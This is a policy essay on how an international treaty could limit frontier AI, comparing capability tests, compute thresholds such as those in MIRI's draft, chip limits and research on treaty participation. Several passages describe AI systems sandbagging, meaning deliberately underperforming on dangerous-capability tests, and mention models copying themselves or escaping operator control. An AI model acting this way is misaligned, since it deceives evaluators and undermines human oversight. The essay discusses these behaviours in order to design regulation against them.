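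*The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome*, an essay by a lawyer, argues against defining a ban by the outcome it is meant to prevent. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. Suppose a law forbids building AI that could cause human extinction. Until a disaster happens, the developer can deny that its model fits the description and the prosecutor has no event to cite as evidence, and by the time one happens it is too late to prosecute. A useful ban therefore has to forbid something earlier that officials can identify in time to act.

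British law on drink-driving changed similarly. Prosecutors once had to prove that alcohol had impaired a driver's ability to drive. The Road Safety Act of 1967 made it an offence to drive with more than 80 milligrams of alcohol in 100 millilitres of blood, whether or not the person drove badly. Some drivers are dangerous below the limit and others can drive adequately above it, but the police can measure alcohol before anyone crashes.

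The objection is strongest against a ban that depends on actual harm. Courts punish people for creating a danger before anyone is hurt, for example by storing explosives in a flat. This is harder to apply to AI because experts often disagree about whether a particular model could escape control, whereas the danger of explosives is undisputed. A developer could find sincere, well-qualified witnesses to say that its model could not escape. Disputes between states are even harder to resolve because there may be no court that both governments accept.

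"Control" is also ambiguous. A stolen model that obeys the thief's every instruction is still under human control, but presumably not in the sense that Xi or the campaigners intend.

### Using capability tests as legal triggers

A treaty could replace the prediction with a test. It could forbid developers to release, or train further, any model that completes an agreed set of dangerous tasks, such as copying itself to an outside computer against its operators' instructions. Inspectors would then only have to establish what the model did in the test.

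A model's score on a capability test depends partly on how the test is run. Google's 2023 technical report on its Gemini models compared Gemini Ultra with OpenAI's GPT-4 on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects. With five worked examples before each question, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7 per cent and GPT-4 scored 86.4 per cent. When each model reasoned through every question 32 times and the testers combined its answers, Gemini Ultra scored 90.0 per cent and GPT-4 scored 87.3 per cent. A legal threshold of 85 per cent would have covered only GPT-4 under the first method but both models under the second. A threshold of 88 per cent would have covered neither model under the first method and only Gemini Ultra under the second.

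The number of attempts matters even more for rare successes. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 2 per cent of independent attempts. The chance that a tester sees at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − 0.98ⁿ,

which is about 18 per cent for 10 attempts and 87 per cent for 100. A tester with a small budget would probably report that the model cannot do the task, and one with a larger budget would probably report that it can. A criminal who ran the model thousands of times would almost certainly succeed.

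Developers could also train a model to do badly on tests. Van der Weij, Hofstätter, Jaffe and colleagues showed in *AI Sandbagging* (2024) that they could prompt GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to underperform on tests of dangerous knowledge while still doing well on harmless ones. Volkswagen did something similar with about 11 million diesel cars, whose software recognised laboratory emissions tests and cut pollution only during those tests. Regulators kept emissions limits after the scandal broke in 2015, and the European Union added on-road tests.

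A treaty can give capability tests legal effect if it treats successes and failures differently. If a model completes a dangerous task and a second team can repeat the result, the model has that ability, at least under those conditions. If it fails, the testers may not have tried hard enough. A success could therefore automatically trigger a ban or strict controls, while a failure would lead only to a temporary clearance that lapses when the developer changes the model or testers find better methods. The treaty would also have to specify the testing tools and a minimum number of attempts, or governments could get a favourable result by running weak tests.

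Choosing the testers may be harder than designing the tests. The United States would not trust a Chinese laboratory's report that its own model had failed the tests, and China would be equally suspicious of an American laboratory's report. Yet Anthropic's chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to the company's Mythos model, according to MacCarthy and Schonander, who think such access should not even be on the agenda. Testers from a neutral body could more plausibly work inside the developer's building, so that no copy of the model leaves. The developer would still have reason to fear that the results would leak.

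Tests also come late, because a laboratory must at least partly train a model before anyone can test it. By then, someone may have stolen the model, or it may be able to evade its operators. Testing at intervals during training would reduce this risk if inspectors knew the training was under way.

### Listing the steps that come before

Another reply to the lawyer's objection is to forbid particular activities that could lead to superintelligence. For example, *A Narrow Path* would prohibit AI systems that improve other AI systems. This is closer to the treaties on hijacking and terrorist finance, which name specific acts. But programmers routinely use AI to write code, including code for training new models. The drafters would have to say whether the ban applies as soon as a model corrects an engineer's program or only when it designs and trains its successor without human review.

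The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group that wants to prevent superintelligence, has drafted a treaty that would limit computing and restrict research. Developers could train medium-sized models only by approved methods, and officials would update the list of restricted research as the field changed. Inspectors could interview researchers and protect whistleblowers, which is feasible because, by MIRI's estimate, only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. MIRI has not yet settled the details of the research rules.

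The rules would have to separate research into general AI from research into narrow tools. They might require a developer to declare one specific task, such as predicting how proteins interact. But a developer of general-purpose models could declare the task of predicting the next word in a text, which is how training for those models begins. An expert committee could reject that declaration, or ban any method that works equally well when other researchers apply it to an unrelated field. That ban would also cover many harmless statistical techniques.

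A committee could correct such mistakes faster than governments could amend a treaty. But developers and governments would press it hard to approve their projects, and its members would need to understand secret algorithms well enough to judge them. Large projects are easier to find by the chips and electricity they use.

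## Defining advanced AI by computing power and hardware

Drafters who cannot agree on a definition of advanced AI can instead limit the computation used to develop it. If a Chinese ministry's laboratory and a Californian startup run the same program on the same chips for a month, they perform the same number of operations. A limit on operations therefore applies to both, whether or not the state controls them.

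MIRI's draft treaty, published with commentary in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), limits computing power as a proxy for what a model can do. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can confidently predict them before training. They also argue that numerical limits prevent disputes over the meaning of words. One precedent they cite is the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons.

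That precedent also shows that a numerical limit can lead states to argue about measurements instead of wording. American scientists had to estimate the size of Soviet explosions from the tremors, and in the 1980s the US government said the Soviet Union had probably exceeded the cap. The United States ratified the treaty only in 1990, after the two sides had agreed on better ways to measure explosions.

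### Estimating the size of a training run

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word, in a huge body of text. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make the prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. The usual estimate is therefore

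training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

DeepSeek trained its open-weight model V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, and the model uses 37 billion parameters for each token. The estimate is

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

floating-point operations, or FLOP. Scher and colleagues give about the same figure.

The formula's result depends on which parameters are counted. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but activates only a small share of them for each token. An official who put the total into the formula would get 6 × 10^25 operations, about eighteen times too many. A treaty should therefore limit the operations that the chips actually perform and use the formula only as a check.

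Drafters also have to define a single operation. Chips can calculate with numbers of 32, 16 or 8 bits, and shorter numbers are less exact but faster. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, although developers mostly train large models with shorter numbers. A literal reading of that definition would allow a developer to perform any number of 16-bit operations. MIRI's draft avoids this by counting either the equivalent number of 16-bit operations or the total in whatever format the developer used, whichever is higher.

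### The thresholds in MIRI's draft

Article I forbids parties to develop superintelligence, which Article II defines as AI able to "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody could prove a breach of this outcome-based ban in time, so the draft also sets limits that inspectors can check in advance.

| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval |
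| Training above 10^22 FLOP | Report in advance and obtain approval |
| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Any training above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Holding a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents | Only in a declared and monitored facility |

A developer planning a run in the monitored range would have to submit its code and training data and use only approved methods. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. A technical body could then ask for copies of the model during training and halt the run if it saw worrying behaviour. The body could also authorise exceptions, even above 10^24, for purposes such as medicine or self-driving cars.

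The approval rule gives each country a veto over the other's medium-sized projects. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version from If Anyone Builds It, treated 30 days' silence from an international agency as approval. In the later version, an American or Chinese official could stop a project by a company from the other country just by not signing. Each government might be more willing to hold this veto than to be subject to it.

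Post-training is the further training a developer gives a model after its initial training on a large body of data. The draft also uses the term for any training of a model that existed before the agreement. Scher and colleagues estimate that by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP. People already have copies of many of these models, so the draft does not prohibit their use. The 10^23 FLOP limit on post-training is meant to prevent anyone from improving them much.

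The ban covers "any post-training run" above the limit, but the definitions do not specify whether to add together successive runs on the same model. A developer could divide the work into a dozen runs of just under 10^22 FLOP without having to report any of them. The EU's AI Act avoids this by counting the "cumulative amount of computation" used to train a model.

Scher and colleagues call MIRI's numbers guesses and say that nobody knows how much training would produce dangerous abilities. They set the ban's threshold a little below the computing power used to train DeepSeek-V3, to leave a margin for better methods. Many developers had long since passed that threshold. MIRI's *Summary* says that by 2025 about 30 models had used more than 10^25 FLOP, starting with GPT-4.

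### Presuming the purpose

Article II(2)(a) links the limits in Article IV to the ban on superintelligence. If AI development is unauthorised and violates those limits, the parties "shall" assume that it aims to create superintelligence. A government that found a secret training run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP would therefore not have to prove what the developer intended or what the model could become.

Under Article XII, parties with credible evidence of an attempt to build superintelligence may impose sanctions and, as a last resort, carry out cyber or military attacks. Training a large model without permission is presumed to be such an attempt, with no stated way to rebut the presumption. A university that did this with a large weather model would legally be trying to build superintelligence, though any attack would still have to be necessary and proportionate.

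The meaning of "limits" is also unclear. The word certainly covers the two bans, but it may also cover the approval rule. In that case, an unreported run slightly above 10^22 FLOP, which a small laboratory could perform in a few weeks, would trigger the presumption. Negotiators should restrict the presumption to the bans and let the accused party answer it before anyone uses force.

### What sixteen chips can do

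Inspectors can count chips but cannot see the operations those chips perform, so MIRI's draft limits the hardware that anyone may hold without monitoring. The draft measures hardware in H100s, Nvidia chips that each perform 989 trillion (roughly 10^15) 16-bit operations per second. Sixteen H100s cost about 500,000 dollars in 2025.

Chips spend part of their time waiting for data. If they achieve 40 per cent of their top speed, sixteen H100s perform

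16 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10^15 FLOP per second.

At that rate, they take about 18 days (1.6 million seconds) to reach 10^22 FLOP and about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

Scher and colleagues' figures of 7.3 days and two years assume 8-bit numbers, which double the speed, and 50 per cent utilisation. They conclude that someone cheating could reach the monitoring threshold on undeclared chips, but that reaching the banned level would be impractical. This holds for a new model, but the ban on post-training starts at 10^23. On their assumptions, someone could give an existing open-weight model a forbidden amount of further training in 73 days using sixteen chips, which the draft does not require anyone to declare. A limit of eight chips, which they mention as a possible revision, would only double the time.

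To stop owners from evading the limit by spreading chips around, the draft counts chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, have links faster than 25 gigabits per second between their host machines, or are networked to work together. The draft also sets a memory limit, because chips with a lot of memory make it easier to train a model across several small sites. Parties would have to move every cluster larger than the limit to a declared facility within 120 days of the treaty taking effect. Private companies could keep their chips and data centres, so the rule does not favour state ownership.

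Smaller undeclared clusters are harder to find. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services can probably locate data centres with about 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect detection to be difficult below 100. They concede that enforcing a limit of 16 would be challenging. Inspectors would depend on sales records, whistleblowers and the help of local authorities, so a government that wanted to cheat could obstruct them.

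### The 2023 draft and the European threshold

Two years before MIRI, Miotti, who went on to lead ControlAI, proposed the same upper limit of 10^24 FLOP and regulation above 10^21 FLOP. A single H100 chip running at 40 per cent of its peak speed reaches 10^21 FLOP in 29 days, so the rules would have covered quite small research groups. The draft calls its thresholds "imperfect proxies" and adds a separate ban on human-level AI.

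The two drafts differ most in how they treat existing models. Miotti's would prohibit even possessing or using systems above the upper limit. Since GPT-4 was already well above that limit, a government that joined would have had to take the model away from millions of users. MIRI's draft allows existing models to stay in use, which makes it easier to accept but less protective if one of them turns out to be dangerous.

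The European Union's threshold is higher and has milder consequences. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, officials presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer then has extra duties but may still train and sell the model. The European Commission can also impose these duties on the developer of a model below the threshold because of the model's abilities or impact. Relying on officials' judgement works in the Union because its members already accept the Commission's authority, but neither the United States nor China is likely to let a foreign official classify its models.

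The Commission must update the threshold when changes in algorithms or hardware make this necessary, but it has been slow to do so. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that the figure dated from 2023 and tens of models would soon pass it. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one, even though its rules for such models were due to become enforceable in August. Legislators did amend the Act in July, postponing its duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 and August 2028, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*.

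The table shows how many H100s a developer would need to reach each threshold in 100 days at 40 per cent use. It includes the FRONTIER Act, the American bill with a threshold of 10^26.

| Threshold (FLOP) | Source | Consequence | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | Miotti | Regulation | 1 |
| 10^22 | Scher and colleagues | Approval and monitoring | 3 |
| 10^23 | Scher and colleagues | Ban on post-training | 29 |
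| 10^24 | Scher and colleagues; Miotti | Ban | 290 |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act | Presumption of high impact | 2,900 |
| 10^26 | FRONTIER Act | Duties for developers | 29,000 |

The last column gives a rough idea of how hard each threshold would be to enforce. A quick run of 10^26 FLOP would need so many chips that other governments would probably notice the data centre. A run of 10^24 FLOP would need only about 290 chips, which they might well miss. A lower threshold would prevent more of the dangerous training if everyone obeyed it, but it would be easier to break in secret.

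### How better methods wear a threshold down

A fixed threshold allows more capable models every year, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same result with less computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a developer could match a 10^24 FLOP run with 10^22 FLOP after a little over four years, since 3^4.2 ≈ 100. Reaching a level of ability that originally took a banned training run would then need no approval, and sixteen chips could do it in 18 days.

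The hardware limit would lose its effect even sooner. After two and a half years, one H100 could do what sixteen do now (3^2.5 ≈ 16). According to the paper, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and governments might be unable to monitor them and should not want to.

Some advances also come much faster than the average. According to the same research, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of average progress at once. A committee that lowered the threshold by a third or a half each year would have been far too slow.

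MIRI's research restrictions are meant to prevent this, but they require the kind of definitions that the FLOP limits were supposed to make unnecessary. Officials would have to decide, for example, which training methods would "significantly increase model capabilities toward superintelligent performance", as MIRI's summary puts it. The FLOP limits could still work for a few years without such a decision, but they would not last for the decades that MIRI intends.

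#### Learning from a stronger model

In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The computing that went into the stronger model does not count towards the new model's total.

In January 2025, DeepSeek published several small models that it had improved with about 800,000 examples, mostly from its much larger R1 model. One of them, based on an existing 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, scored 72.6 per cent on a 2024 American mathematics contest. R1 scored 79.8 per cent. Suppose that the examples averaged 5,000 tokens and that the small model went through them twice. The extra training would then have used

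6 × (32 × 10^9) × (8 × 10^9) ≈ 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP,

which is well below MIRI's monitoring threshold. Sixteen H100s could do it in three days.

Counting the computing used to produce the examples would hardly change the total. Also counting all of R1's training would put the small model above 10^24, but the same rule would apply to anyone who trained a model on web pages containing AI-written text.

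Distillation weakens a complete ban less than it weakens a reporting rule. If nobody may train a stronger model, distillation mostly spreads abilities that already exist. Under a reporting rule like the European one, leading developers keep producing stronger models, and others can copy much of the improvement using too little computing power to reach the threshold.

#### Computing after training

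A model can also use more computing on each question by writing out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Under MIRI's draft, reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers and helps teach it to reason, counts as training, but the computing that the finished model uses to reason does not. A company could therefore give a lawful model a hundred times as much computing per question without getting closer to the limit.

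Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* dates an acceleration in AI abilities to the months when developers began using more reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. Because these changes happened at the same time, their effects cannot be separated in the data. One of Epoch's four measures showed no acceleration, possibly because it allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Evidence from OpenAI is consistent with the other three measures. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi observes that OpenAI's base models changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and infers that almost all the progress in those years came after the first stage of training.

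Scher and colleagues admit their draft would not be enough if an existing model could cause a catastrophe. Governments would then have to control how people run models as well as how they train them, which would require more intrusive inspection. Scher and colleagues thought their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, in late 2025. Models have since become much better at finding and exploiting security flaws, so a treaty signed today would carry more risk if it left every existing model in service.

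### The sudden fall in pretraining loss

Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of a language model's training, in which it learns to predict text. Developers track it by the model's loss, a number that falls as the predictions improve. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by the company's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, gives the loss of its models on a sample of the company's code. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a model that started to solve open problems in mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the probability that a model typically gave to the correct next token rose from 37 per cent for GPT-3.5 to 47 per cent for the model with the lowest loss.

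The evaluation group METR found that loss in these figures fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast (Cotra and Denain, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). OpenAI expects further major abilities to appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Going from 0.76 to 0.69 would take more than three years at the old rate but five to six months at the new one.

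This does not mean that a FLOP threshold now loses effectiveness seven times as fast. A developer can reduce loss by using more computing, which counts toward a threshold, or by finding better methods, which does not. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and to a smaller extent to AI's own contributions. On the forum LessWrong, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied its accumulated research and spare computing all at once, which would make part of the fall in loss a one-time effect.

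Other reasons for caution are that the sample of code is small and that the philosopher Toby Ord, as thezvi reports, suspects a measurement artefact. Two broader measures of ability show no similar break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR researchers suggested on 5 December, only as a hypothesis, that this may be because models differ in how well they use additional output.

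Even so, the break is a good reason not to write a steady rate of progress into a treaty. To adjust a threshold, officials need to know how quickly methods are improving inside companies, which guard that information. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators unusual access but redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. A treaty body with Chinese and American staff would meet much stronger resistance.

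### Limiting loss or research computing instead

Pachocki proposes that developers agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross them only when they can understand and monitor their models better. Unlike a FLOP threshold, such a limit would account for better pretraining methods. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded by publishing the company's own loss curve, but notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that reinforcement learning doesn't affect loss and that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. OpenAI concedes that reasoning greatly improves a model's abilities without reducing its loss.

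Loss is also hard to compare between companies, because they divide text into tokens differently and test their models on different data. Microsoft could compare one of its models with OpenAI's only because it used the same token system and OpenAI let it use the same test data. Under a treaty, someone would have to choose the test text and keep it secret. If an American body chose it, Chinese developers would suspect that their American competitors had trained on it. A FLOP count avoids this problem. Inspectors can also estimate it before training starts, whereas they can measure loss only once a model exists.

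Another proposal would regulate how companies use their computing power. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log all their chip time by purpose and shift it away from research that makes models more capable. In the paper's example, that research falls from 66 to 20 per cent of chip time, while serving customers takes 51 per cent. The scheme would cover experiments too small to reach any threshold on single runs. But someone has to decide which research makes models more capable, and Dean and Larsen say that their basic method could not withstand cheating by companies. They think extra auditing could reduce the error to about 6 per cent. Auditors could apply the scheme to state laboratories as well as private companies if the state let them see the logs.

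### Whom a threshold burdens

A threshold that applies to everyone can still burden some countries much more than others. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. Raising it from 10^25 to 10^26 would exempt a company that trains at 3 × 10^25 but not one that trains at 10^27.

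The same arithmetic would be central to talks between the United States, which leads in advanced chips, and China, whose companies are strong in open-weight models. If the largest American training runs used 10^27 FLOP and the largest Chinese ones 10^26, a cap at 10^26 would restrict only American developers. A cap at 10^24 would require American developers to shrink their largest runs by a factor of 1,000 and Chinese developers by a factor of 100. If both countries instead promised to cut their runs by 90%, the Americans would keep their tenfold lead.

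The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent for setting limits below existing levels, also fixed the battleship tonnage of the United States, Britain and Japan in a ratio of about 5:5:3. Many Japanese officers resented the ratio, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty. China would probably object to a permanent ratio too. An equal cap therefore has a better chance of lasting, although the United States would give up more to get it.

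The paper proposing the draft treaty acknowledges that it "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". This is only partly right, because the draft lets companies keep using their existing models. If American companies had the best models when the treaty took effect, nobody could lawfully train better ones while the limits held. That would prevent the United States from extending its lead and China from closing it.

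The hardware rules would be harder on China than on the United States. According to Scher and colleagues, Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the most advanced ones, and only ASML makes the machines that print them. China is still building its own supply chain. Under Article VI, both the United States and China would have to consent to any transfer of chip-making equipment, so American officials could block the machines China needs to catch up. China could also block equipment for American plants, but this would hurt the United States less because it can already buy advanced chips from Taiwan.

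The ban on research would also take away one of the best options for a country short of chips: using them more efficiently. A FLOP threshold on its own rewards efficiency, since a developer with better methods gets a stronger model from the same amount of computation. Chinese negotiators might therefore accept the threshold but resist the research ban, even though the threshold would not stay effective without it.

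These limits are the same for a model that stays on a company's servers and one that anyone can download. American officials might want a lower threshold for open-weight models, but that would mainly restrict Chinese companies. With a single threshold, Chinese companies could still publish any model they had lawfully trained. Users could then run those models on sixteen unmonitored chips and train them further, up to the post-training limit, while an American company that kept its model private would remain easier to inspect.

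## The trade-off between wide membership and precise rules

A treaty rule can be precise without being deep. Precision is how exactly the text fixes what it regulates. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) defines depth as how far a treaty makes its parties depart from what they would have done without it. A cap of 10^30 operations on training runs would be as precise as a cap of 10^24, but it would require no change from developers, since none is near 10^30. Many negotiators conflate precision with depth when they assume that a treaty can have either many members or demanding rules.

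Vague wording can hide how little or how much a text demands. Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* points out that in the White House accord of September 2026 the companies "believe" each of them "should" adopt controls and audits. The word "will" appears only where they promise to meet regularly. A ban on AI that "threatens human control" might forbid most of what companies plan or none of it, and two governments could sign it with opposite expectations. If the text contains a number, each government can work out what it and its rivals would give up, so a precise draft starts arguments that vague wording would postpone.

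| | Shallow | Deep |
|---|---|---|
| Precise | The 1972 interim agreement on strategic arms, which froze American and Soviet land-based missile launchers at roughly their existing numbers | The 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km |
| Imprecise | The White House accord with AI companies | The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans germs that have no peaceful "justification" |

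Depth is hard to measure because it depends on what would have happened otherwise. Suppose the largest training runs would double in size every year without a treaty. A freeze at today's size would require nothing on the first day, but after three years it would hold developers to an eighth of the size they would have reached.

### Easy promises and good compliance

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom responded to lawyers and political scientists who had found that states usually keep their treaties, with little threat of punishment. These scholars blamed most breaches on unclear texts, weak administration or economic shocks, and recommended technical help and transparency instead of sanctions.

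Downs and colleagues accept that compliance with international agreements is high but doubt that this shows the agreements change what governments do. They imagine a school board member who finds that orchestras with 75 per cent fewer rehearsals make no more mistakes in concert. She concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money, but the orchestras may have switched to easier music. Governments also choose which agreements to sign, and they can easily comply with one that requires only what they already planned to do.

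A model of tariff cuts shows why deeper promises need more enforcement. Two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent and agree to cut them. Each would gain for a while by cheating, and as the cuts get larger, this temptation grows faster than the benefits of the deal. To deter cheating on a 5 per cent cut, each country has to threaten two periods of high tariffs. Even a threat to retaliate for ever would support a cut of only about 37 per cent.

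The history of arms control partly supports them. SALT II, which followed the 1972 agreement, would have let the two sides increase their nuclear weapons by 50 to 70 per cent. The Washington Naval Treaty required much more of its members, and they broke it repeatedly. One Japanese and one Italian cruiser each exceeded its announced size by 20 per cent.

The 1987 missile treaty is harder to reconcile with this argument. Downs and colleagues are reluctant to count the arms cuts of that period as deep, because the cuts are measured against a Soviet system that had since disappeared. But the United States and the Soviet Union signed this treaty two years before the Berlin Wall fell, and it required them to destroy a whole class of weapons under on-site inspection. Its main sanction was the right to withdraw, which the United States used in 2019 after accusing Russia of a breach.

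Choosing a better thing to regulate can make a treaty much easier to enforce. From 1954 to 1978, governments tried to limit the oil that tankers discharged at sea, but tankers discharged between three and thirty times the legal limit. A new convention then required tankers to carry ballast water in separate tanks so that it would not mix with oil. Port officials could check for the tanks and detain any ship without them, costing its operator about $20,000 a day. Compliance became almost perfect. An AI treaty based on counting chips in data centres would likewise be easier to enforce than one that limited what models might do.

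Downs and colleagues suggest that governments could agree on demanding rules by admitting only states that will rarely need to break them. They say they do not know whether governments must sometimes choose between a demanding treaty and one with many members.

### Why countries stay out

In *A Theory of International Cooperation*, Barrett (1998) considers it harder to stop states from refusing to join a treaty than to stop members from breaking it. Under international law, states are expected to keep the treaties they have joined, but they are not obliged to join any. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) starts from the fact that no outside authority can enforce the agreement. The members have to deter desertion themselves, by threatening a response that they would want to carry out.

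In the simplest version of the 1998 model, cooperating costs a country *c*, and every country gains *d* for each country that cooperates. If *z* countries cooperate, each of them gets

−c + dz,

and each of the others gets dz without paying anything. Let *c* be 10 and *d* be 1. If twenty countries cooperate, each gets 10. A country that leaves gets 19, provided the rest carry on. They could threaten to stop cooperating too, but they would still get 9 each by carrying on and nothing by stopping. The threat is empty, so countries will leave.

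An agreement among eleven countries is stable, and each country gains 1. If one leaves, the other ten gain nothing by continuing, so they have no reason not to stop. If they stop, the country that left loses its gain of 1. But this stable agreement is worth only 11 in total, while the unstable agreement among twenty would have been worth 200.

In general, all *N* countries can keep cooperating only if *N* is at most c/d + 1, which limits each country's net gain to *d*. Barrett therefore concludes that the world's 200 or so countries can sustain full cooperation only when the gains are small, "when a global agreement isn't really needed".

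This result might not apply to frontier AI. In Barrett's model, the remaining members still benefit from restraint after one country leaves. But if one unregulated developer were enough to cause a disaster, the remaining members would gain nothing from restraint, so their threat to resume training would be believable. A pact between the few leading countries could then last. However, the threat would deter only governments that feared the disaster, and carrying it out would make the disaster more likely.

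Members can also punish outsiders directly. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer restricts trade between parties and non-parties, and nearly every country has joined. The Kyoto Protocol had no such restriction.

Barrett adds that a threat strong enough to keep countries from leaving will also keep them from cheating, because the worst a cheater can do is behave as if it had left. This assumes that the others notice the cheating. A country has to announce that it is leaving an AI treaty, but it can train a forbidden model in secret and keep benefiting from the other members' restraint.

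### When members may take on different duties

Eleven states, ranked from strictest to laxest, vote on one pollution limit for all members. If all eleven join, the sixth state is in the middle and gets the limit it prefers. If only the five strictest join, the third state's preference prevails, and the limit is tighter. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, uses this example to show that the trade-off follows from the assumption that every member must accept the same limit.

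Without that assumption, the trade-off disappears. Suppose two states want clean water and a third cares little about it. The first two gain nothing by loosening their own limits to attract the third, because the third wants to keep polluting but does not want its neighbours to pollute more. The first two can keep their strict limits and offer the third a looser one that is still below its current emissions.

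Gilligan also works through a case with five states. Without a treaty, four of them emit 1 unit each and the fifth emits 2, for a total of 6. If the four make a treaty alone, total emissions fall to about 3.5. If the fifth joins on easier terms, they fall to about 2.2. The fifth state cuts only from 2 to 1.34, but in return the other four cut their combined emissions from about 1.5 to 0.8.

The fifth state would have preferred to stay out and let the others clean up. Gilligan rules this out by assuming that no treaty takes effect until every invited state accepts. Separate terms also take time to negotiate. Thompson and Verdier, in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design*, point out that offering everyone the same agreement wastes incentives on states that would have joined for less, while tailored agreements multiply the bargaining required. The GATT's members accepted the extra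 bargaining when they wrote a separate import promise for Poland.

Whether giving members different duties would help an AI treaty depends on how each country contributes to the overall danger. With pollution, a tonne from one country does about as much harm as a tonne from another, so strict members can make up for a lax one. But if the danger from AI comes from the single most dangerous model, a looser cap for one leading country would set the level of risk for everyone, however strict the other members were.

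Different duties are easier to defend for countries without frontier developers. One such country might only have to report its large data centres, and another might have to license exports of chip-making machines. Neither arrangement would loosen the limits on the leading developers.

### A test on environmental treaties

The most useful test of the trade-off comes from Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?* They counted how many ratifications each of 211 environmental treaties and protocols, all open to every country, had by 2006. The counts ranged from 1 to 180. They also recorded whether each text contained certain features, such as numerical targets or monitoring. They then used a regression to estimate how the number of ratifications changes with each feature, controlling for the treaty's subject and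 how many years it had been open.

| Feature of the treaty | Difference in ratifications | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical targets | −30% | Yes |
| Monitoring | +6% | No |
| Enforcement | +6% | No |
| A procedure for settling disputes | +29% | Yes |
| Help for all members | +79% | Yes |
| Help for developing countries | +648% | Yes |
| Its own secretariat | −34% | Yes |

Bernauer and colleagues conclude that governments do not have to weaken a treaty to attract members. The first row is less encouraging for the drafters of an AI treaty. It records whether a treaty sets any numerical target, however easy, so it measures precision more directly than depth. A treaty that let every country double its emissions would count as having specific obligations. But numerical targets usually require some change, so the 30 per cent probably reflects both precision and depth.

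The finding on monitoring and enforcement is weaker than it looks, because the coding records only whether a treaty has such provisions, and Bernauer and colleagues admit that many may be nominal. Nominal provisions give a government little reason to avoid a treaty. An AI treaty that let foreign officials into company data centres would place much heavier demands on its members.

The data also cover only treaties that governments concluded, so they do not show what was lost when negotiators removed demanding parts beforehand or never reached agreement. The very large figure for help to developing countries needs similar caution, because negotiators are likely to offer help when they particularly want those countries to join.

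The number of ratifications is also a poor measure of an agreement's success on a problem where a few countries matter most. The Kyoto Protocol had 109 ratifications by the date of the count, well above the 64 that the regression predicts, but the United States had not ratified it.

Other research is no more conclusive. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a paper on the GATT and the WTO, notes that the few studies comparing many agreements have found little support for the trade-off. Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, argue that the trade-off appears when a large group negotiates its first agreement, because the members want such different things, and fades in later ones. If they are right, a treaty limiting frontier AI could face the trade-off, since it would be a first agreement.

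### An illustration: two ways of scoring a treaty

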